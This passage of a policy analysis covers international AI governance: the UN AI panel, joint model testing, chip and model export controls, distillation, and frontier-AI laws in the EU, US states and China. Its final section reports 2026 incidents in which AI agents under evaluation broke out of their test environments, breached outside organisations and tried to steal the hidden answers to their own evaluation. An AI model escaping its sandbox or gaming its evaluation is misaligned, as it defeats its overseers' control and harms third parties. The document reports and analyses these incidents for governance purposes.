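The safety report has a narrower scope than the UN panel, covering what general-purpose AI can do, the risks that are emerging, and how well developers manage them. The panel's mandate extends to AI's opportunities and impacts, including those related to jobs, education, human rights and culture, but excludes military uses. Neither the report nor the panel recommends particular policies. The panel's reports also have a formal audience, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

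More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 safety report, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). For the *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim edition on safeguards and risk management, the advisers gave only technical feedback. The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Twenty-one of those countries are outside both the Network and the European Union. The members serve in a personal capacity, so governments do not get a vote through their citizens on the panel.

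Neither body tests models or can demand a company's internal results. They depend on what developers, institutes and researchers publish or volunteer, and governments often have access to little more. The UN panel writes that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". On chemical and biological misuse, for example, the panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but lists the size of the risk among the questions it cannot answer confidently. The secrecy around CBRN tests may be one reason, although good evidence on such a rare event would be hard to get anyway. Military matters, another part of the subject, are excluded.

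The panel has a mandate from states, which can be measured by the General Assembly's vote to appoint its members. The vote was 117 to two, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Another 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not record a vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". States have not held a comparable vote on the safety report. They support it by being willing to nominate advisers, which commits them to very little.

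The Assembly's vote does not commit governments to the panel's findings, either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the AI panel with the UN's climate panel. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments give administrative guidance, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way, and the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

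Independence from companies is harder to establish. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Tech Policy Press criticises the preliminary report for naming its donors without saying how much they gave or on what conditions, and for including no declarations of members' interests. It does not take this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. It also objects that the report presents a consensus, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements. That seems the more serious complaint for a government without its own experts, which would have no other way to learn which findings the members disputed.

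The most recent safety report came out on 3 February 2026, before India's AI summit. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July and its first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping that incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents, and AI safety may be becoming a collective security problem, no longer only a matter of how companies govern themselves. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

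### Would wider participation slow or politicise testing?

The case for keeping joint testing small is that each additional country adds translation, legal clearance and people who can object to an unwelcome result. The usual cautionary example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that its assessments take six to seven years and have become harder to approve as climate change has become more political. At the current pace of AI development, a test result that arrived six years late would be useless.

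But much of that delay comes from giving governments a say over the text. The UN panel, which has members from 37 countries, has no such procedure. It first met on 3 March 2026, published a report within four months and responded to a summer incident by September. This is only partial evidence about how quickly a large group could carry out testing, because reviewing research is easier than agreeing on how to score an agent, and the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A small membership does not guarantee speed either. The Network has ten members and seems to have published no joint exercise of the whole group since July 2025.

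Political disputes have affected both the Network and the UN. The most damaging political intervention in model testing in 2026 came from within the Network, when one founding participant in its pilot asked companies to keep their models from another. At the UN, Ukraine abstained in the vote and expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. UN agencies also compete over mandates and money, according to Oweke. Such disputes could delay a joint test.

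The argument for exclusion is stronger for unreleased models. A government that examines a rival's best model may learn how to copy it or attack with it, even if its scientists act in good faith. Most of this risk does not apply to models that anyone can already use.

Supporters of wider participation reply that governments left out of a small group will not accept its results. Suppose the Network tested a Chinese model, found it dangerous and asked other governments to block it. The Chinese government would probably dismiss the finding because it came from institutes that had excluded China, one of which says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The U.S. government would probably dismiss a Chinese finding too. A finding is not much use for stopping a dangerous model if the government responsible for the developer rejects it.

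Many states want a larger role. In the Assembly, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China in favour of fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for an AI watchdog with the power to verify compliance, while OpenAI promoted a rival system under American leadership. Neither the United States nor China joined the request. Wanting to be included does not show that these governments would reject a good test they had no part in. Being included does not guarantee agreement either, since the United States voted against a panel with two American members.

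The speed and security objections are strongest for unreleased models and CBRN, and much weaker for everything else. The Network could therefore invite many more countries to design tests and run them on released models, while limiting early access to a few. This would also let outsiders partly check the work of those few. If an institute published its protocol and pre-release results for the less sensitive tests, other countries could repeat those tests after the model's release and compare scores. Some differences would have innocent causes, because developers often change a model or its safeguards between the test and the launch, so the institute would have to record exactly which version it tested. Someone would also have to pay for computers and trained staff in countries that have neither. Outsiders would still have to take the CBRN results on trust.

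## Controlling chips, models and know-how across borders

Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if the same ability soon appears everywhere else. To prevent that, a government must control the risk sources, which is the subject of the World Internet Conference's second gap. Advanced chips are much easier to stop than model weights, because chips are expensive objects made in a few factories, while weights are a file that can cross a border in hours.

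| Risk source | How it crosses borders | Who could stop it | Can anyone take it back? | International rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sale, resale, smuggling | Supplier countries | Only by seizing them | Voluntary export lists, with no common AI chip limit |
| Rented computing | Remote login to a data centre | Cloud company or its government | Yes, by closing the account | None specific to AI |
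| Open weights | Download | Developer or its government, before release | No | None |
| Closed weights | Hacking or a leak | Developer | No, once others have copies | Cybercrime treaties outlaw hacking |
| Distilled abilities | Mass querying of a model | Developer, by blocking accounts | No | None specific to AI |
| Published research | Reading | Author or employer, before publication | No | None |
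| Staff | Emigration or a new job | Employers and governments | Rarely | Human rights law protects the right to leave a country |

### Chips and the countries that supply them

Advanced AI chips are hard to make without a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American developers buy, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened their rules on exporting advanced chipmaking technology to China. Computing power is scarce there as a result, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

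The United States can also restrict sales by foreign companies. Its rules cover foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American parts or were made with controlled American technology. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, these rules have prevented ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced equipment to Chinese customers, and inspired China to write a similar rule.

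American policy on finished chips has been less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip from its older Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau then pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China, according to records released by a congressional committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

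Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), which points to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

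The halt did not come from a new American ban on these chips. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

The main international regime for sensitive exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The lists include some electronics and computers, but the American limits on AI chips go further. Changing the lists requires consensus among the members, which include Russia but not China.

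### Smuggling and rented computing

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country and ship them on, sometimes with false labels. Export officials try to prevent this by making sellers check their customers. According to Fudan University, the checks in American guidance include where a buyer's money comes from, whether its ultimate owner has links to a restricted country, and whether the buyer was in business before October 2022. The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips that month, so a company founded later could be a shell set up to evade them.

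Estimates of the scale of smuggling vary widely, partly because researchers use different kinds of evidence:

- **Prosecutions.** In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Court cases give a minimum, since they include only smugglers whom investigators caught.
- **Trade documents and interviews.** The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals.
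- **Statistical estimates.** Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked from public evidence about a trade that its participants try to hide, which is why the range is so wide.

The second and third figures are at least compatible. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, an annual rate of roughly 70,000 to 130,000. But the two figures cover different years and possibly different mixes of chips, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

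The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024. The median estimate for chips smuggled into all of China is less than a third of that, and less than a sixth of the number that the US government approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips, legal sales would have added far more computing power than a typical year of smuggling.

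A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in another country. It can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train a model there, and download the weights. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

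In principle, rented computing is easier to control than chips already sold, because a cloud company can close an account in the middle of a training run. But the company has to know who the customer is and what they are using the chips for. A Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or divide a job among several providers. The new rule also works through licences for shipping chips, so it may have less effect on data centres that receive their chips before February.

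### Open release

Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them, and people can train their copies further to remove the safeguards. Preventing the spread is possible only before release, but no international agreement requires a developer or its government to consider the risk to other countries at that stage.

Open weights also have important benefits. A hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and a country without a large developer can adapt one to its own languages. Outside researchers can study how an open model works. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report proposes coordinated governance of open models to detect risks quickly, match the response to their severity and trace who is responsible. Tracing responsibility might deter a careless developer, but weights can't be recalled once they have been released.

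Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Holding it in memory would take 13 Nvidia H100 chips. A criminal group could rent that many chips, but it could not run the model on a laptop. This protection weakens as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

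In January 2025, the United States issued a rule to control exports of advanced models' weights as well as chips. The Commerce Department argued that exporting a model, even to an ally, raised the risk that a country of concern would obtain it, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied.

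### How far behind open models are

Restricting closed models is more useful the longer open ones take to catch up. One way to measure this lag is to find how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about one year.

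CAISI, the US testing institute, estimated a longer lag in May 2026, putting the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate depends on the choice of tests, and a model tuned to well-known benchmarks will look closer to the frontier than it is.

An average can also hide the ability that matters most for safety. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reported in July that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only three months earlier. However, Epoch AI's review found that Mythos's clearest advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities, and that its gain in finding them was uncertain. GLM 5.2 may therefore have caught up only in finding vulnerabilities, which matters less for safety than exploiting them.

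### Theft and distillation

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose control of them if attackers break into its computers or someone with legitimate access leaks a copy. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) list 38 ways of attacking a developer and define five levels of security. They judge that the highest level, protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet achievable.

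In two well-documented cases, people who already had access to a model's weights leaked them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. These leaks did not have the consequences that people fear from the theft of a frontier model today, but the companies could not get their weights back.

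The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw unauthorised access to computers and to cooperate in investigations. China and Russia are not members. The treaty helps members find whoever stole a model's weights, but it does not require developers to secure them. According to RANE, China has considered treating the theft or leaking of its companies' model technology as an offence under its 2015 National Security Law.

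Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not require the original model's weights. The imitator opens accounts with the developer, sends many questions chosen to bring out the desired abilities, and trains its own model on the answers. Much of this looks like ordinary use, and researchers often distil their own models for legitimate reasons.

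In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders cannot check how they linked the accounts to those developers.

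It is unclear how much this helped the imitators. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total about 32 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the exchanges could not have replaced basic training. They could have been valuable later, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Distillation probably explains part of the short lag between closed and open models, but the accusations do not show how much.

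A developer can respond by limiting questions per account, checking customers' identities and sharing signs of suspicious use with its competitors. It can also close an account immediately, though this does not remove what another model has already learned through it.

### Published research and movement of staff

The most important ideas in AI have often spread through papers. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and other groups began reproducing the method within weeks. American export rules generally don't cover published research. A government could ask researchers to withhold a dangerous method, but it would have to recognise the danger before publication, and another group might soon discover the same method.

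Papers usually leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together. Staff take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. An employer can restrict their use of its secrets, but secrets are hard to tell from general experience.

Some cases are clearly theft. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems. Those secrets would have been useful to a developer even without any model weights.

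Governments also restrict the legal movement of people and know-how. The United States treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside an American office. Since October 2022 it has also limited how Americans can help make advanced chips in China. New Chinese rules ban unapproved cross-border transfers of talent in sensitive sectors, according to The Jerusalem Post. They target moves like that of Manus, an AI agent company that shifted employees and operations to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The rules also forbid investors from evading export bans by sending technical staff abroad.

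These restrictions can conflict with human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, with exceptions that include national security. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A treaty that controlled AI researchers as strictly as chips would interfere with the lives of many people who had done nothing dangerous. Researchers who had already left their countries could still teach others.

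### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of controlled exports. Twenty-three relate to AI, 12 to solar power and five to biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

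Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence for those it lists as restricted. They can freely export technologies outside the catalogue but must register the contract. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* includes a statement from China's commerce ministry that explained these rules when discussing an earlier revision of the catalogue.

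The proposed prohibitions include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defence or critical information infrastructure. Restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The list also includes some chip designs.

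The exemptions are broad. The controls would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, even if the model contains restricted technology. They would also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports and Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November.

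The controls treat using a model differently from receiving its technology. For example, a bank in Brazil could send questions to a restricted model on servers in China without the developer needing an export licence. If the bank wanted a copy on its own servers, the controls would apply unless the model was already public.

This arrangement could have some safety benefits. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks and block accounts, and the Chinese government can order it to do so. But remote access lets foreigners misuse the model and gives competitors the access they need to distill it.

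Officials would struggle to manage without the exemption for public technology, so the draft's effect on open models depends on what officials do before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October report by an account affiliated with Chinese state television, six days after the government published the draft. The account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use. Registration could be a useful safeguard if it involves tests for dangerous abilities, but it would hardly affect proliferation if it just records the release.

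The commerce ministry says the proposal is meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and to keep AI under human control. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, Chinese officials had considered broader measures that summer, such as limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and supervising foreign takeovers more closely, particularly in agentic AI. The draft exempts remote access, which lets Chinese companies keep much of their foreign business.

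### Whether controls work

Supporters of export controls mostly argue that the delay they cause gives governments and companies a chance to prepare. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, smaller training runs and less capacity to serve users. There is good evidence that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

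The smuggling estimates are compatible with this, because a control can work without stopping every chip. Even several hundred thousand smuggled chips would be fewer than one large American company might buy in a year. Smugglers also charge more, and their customers may find it harder to get repairs and support.

The short lag is a bigger problem for supporters of chip controls. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and the controls have not kept those models years behind. Developers have made up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods, distillation and rented computing. Reproducing an ability also takes far fewer chips than offering it to hundreds of millions of people. Chip controls can therefore slow a country's AI industry considerably while doing much less to stop a developer from building one dangerous model. If the developer publishes that model's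 weights, others can copy and use it.

Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls, so its length cannot show that the controls failed. Even a few months' delay may also be useful. Mozilla, for example, had time to harden Firefox with Mythos Preview before similar tools became widely available, and the browser updates itself on most people's computers, but a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff might need years to secure its systems.

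The World Internet Conference's 2025 report disagrees, arguing that controls "have not effectively restricted the proliferation of AI", may weaken the countries that impose them, and leave less room for cooperation. The first claim is right if the aim was to prevent other countries from developing advanced AI. It is much less convincing if the aim was delay, which the report does not measure. The sentence making that claim cites only a Brookings article, which predicted that the American rule of January 2025 would harm American leadership. Washington withdrew the rule before most of it applied, so the article could hardly show what controls had achieved.

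The evidence on whether controls hurt cooperation is mixed. China has copied some of the American legal tools, and each new restriction gives the other side a reason to protect its own technology. But in September 2026, after years of chip controls, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The timing doesn't show whether the controls gave China a reason to negotiate or whether the two governments would have cooperated more without them.

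Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prepare for misuse of AI instead of trying to keep the technology in few hands. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their approach, which they call resilience, includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving defences against hacking. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used.

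Some critics object to non-proliferation for two main reasons. It is hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so that one failure or abuse of power can affect everyone. A society that relied on keeping dangerous models secret would be badly prepared when one leaked.

The short lag supports their case for defences. If an ability is likely to become freely available within a year, defenders should start preparing when it first appears, whatever the export rules are. The leaks of weights also show why relying on secrecy is risky.

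But building resilience also takes time, and controls can provide some of it. The disagreement is about how much defenders can do in a few extra months, and what drawbacks the controls have. For software, where companies can distribute a fix in days, a short delay can prevent a lot of damage. For a biological weapon, developing and distributing a vaccine may take much longer than any delay chip controls could achieve. That makes the delay less useful, but it also makes relying on defences alone more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for threats like this, because some harms would be very hard to recover from.

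A government can license large shipments of chips without monitoring what every programmer does. Strict control of model weights, papers and researchers would be much more intrusive and would probably achieve less. The best case is therefore for limited controls on large quantities of advanced chips and rented computing, with governments using the delay these controls create to strengthen their defences.

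### Safety, national advantage and the exporting state

Export controls can make the world safer and also give the exporting country an advantage. If the United States keeps chips from a foreign laboratory that would have trained a dangerous model, other countries may benefit. American companies also face a weaker competitor, and the US military gains an advantage over a rival military. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these effects the government cared about most.

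Some decisions are hard to explain by safety alone. Selling H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue does not make the models trained on them safer. It may make commercial sense, and some American officials also hope sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The rule on overseas data centres came out as President Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The timing does not prove that the rule was a bargaining move, but a country can give up a control in exchange for something it wants more.

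China's catalogue has the same mixture of aims. The October draft that would restrict powerful AI models would also restrict methods of making polysilicon for solar panels, which pose no comparable danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets China's addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that it was confident of leading the world in them. In March 2026 a Chinese research team proposed a way to choose which technologies to restrict. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) links the study to China's need to protect technologies in which it has gained a global advantage.

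A control can be useful even if the motives behind it are mixed, and an agreement that served no country's interests would be unlikely to last. But an export control restricts what leaves a country and generally doesn't restrict what happens inside it. Under the American chip rules, a company in California can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model it likes, subject to other laws. Under the Chinese draft, a company in Beijing could train a model with 3 trillion parameters and use it throughout China without an export licence. Neither set of controls gives other governments a say in whether a company builds such a model.

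The exporting state also makes the rules, grants the exceptions and decides when to end them. Accepting its controls does not give other governments the right to inspect its laboratories, and they have no body to appeal to if it approves a dangerous project at home. Coordination among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands makes it harder for China to buy chipmaking tools, but it does not limit what American developers do with chips.

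An agreement would constrain the exporters as well only if it applied the same limits to domestic and foreign developers and let outsiders check compliance. For example, the United States and China could agree not to train a certain kind of model until it had passed an agreed test, and use export controls against countries that refused to join.

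## National laws with different thresholds and reach

Export controls do little to limit what a developer does in its own country. A few governments have laws that limit this, but they begin to apply at different points in a model's life cycle. Several depend on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The table lists the main binding rules, including the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027.

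| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | California and New York: developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois: large frontier developers | No general law on frontier models | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold |
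| Testing before release | Yes, by the provider | California and New York: developers publish their own risk assessments. Illinois: adds yearly outside audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Yes, for services that could influence public opinion |
| Who may block a model | European Commission | Nobody, under the California and New York laws | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
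| Internal use and research | Lawyers disagree | California and New York: yes, once internal use is "extensive" | Only where an export control applies | No, if the public cannot use the service |

The EU's figure of 10^25 operations is only a presumption. The Commission can put a model below that figure in the same category if its abilities are comparable, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not belong there. Developers in this category must address CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They test their own models, and those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a report before release. Most leading Western developers have signed, though Meta has not, according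 to Euronews (2026). The Commission does not approve models in advance, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press notes. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it.

California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The usual penalty is a fine. The Illinois law is similar but will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

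China regulates the service more than the model, through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), which apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service. The assessment focuses on the content of a model's answers, including politically prohibited material, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how much it would help a hacker.

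The United States has no federal law of this kind, only the voluntary testing framework and the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. Three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

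### One model in several jurisdictions

Suppose a company in California with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It needs no permission to do so. China's rules do not apply, but California's law already does and requires the company to have a published framework. If the company plans to sell the model in the EU, it must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will pass 10^25 operations.

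The company then uses the model internally for four months to write code and help design its successor. Developers often do something like this. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' abilities, that in early 2026 developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

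California requires a company to send the state a confidential summary every three months of the risks from internal use. The company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York defines that word. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. It could assess the model in January, give it more training and new tools every day in February, and disclose nothing until the next quarterly summary if it considered each change minor. The state doesn't get the underlying test data and has no independent way to check the summaries.

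New York's law will require large developers to register, so officials will know who the developers are but not which models they have built. The law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a company could avoid it by keeping the model in California. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a company's internal use of a model, even if some of the employees who use it work in Paris.

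The AI Act clearly applies once the company sells access to the model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. California requires the company to publish the report by the time it releases the model. China's rules apply only if the company or one of its customers offers a service to the Chinese public.

Finally, the company publishes the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, offering them for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, so the company keeps its duties as the provider. Someone who modifies a copy generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less. A group that removed them in a country without a frontier AI law would probably have no duties under any of the rules in the table, although ordinary criminal law would still apply to any attack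 it carried out.

If the model were trained with only 8 × 10^25 operations, it would still be at eight times the EU's threshold but below those of California and New York. If the company had no larger model, neither state's law would cover the company. Unless the internal use fell under the AI Act, the company might not have to tell any government that the model existed.

### The EU's questions about escaped agents

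Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. In one, the breach of Hugging Face, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and tried to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web. In the other, badly configured test environments gave Anthropic's models access to the systems of three organisations.

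Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

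The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

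The exemption is harder to apply to a model that a company has already released. The Next Web describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship, which suggests that it was already on sale. If so, at least some of the testing was not obviously "prior to" release.

The Act might also cover unreleased models, though Pistillo considers the question open. A developer can put an AI system into service "for own use", and Pistillo argues that this includes connecting a general-purpose model to tools and letting staff work with it. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the model would then count as being on the market. But the recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development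 or prototyping before release.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's attack on a real company does not seem to fit that definition, because neither AI company intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It would probably do little to exempt general-purpose models meant for sale. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models does not qualify either. Pistillo uses EU chemicals law as a guide to what would qualify. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a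 year. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively in order to study deception. A test from which agents reached other companies' servers was hardly under controlled conditions, though a court need not follow the comparison with chemicals law.

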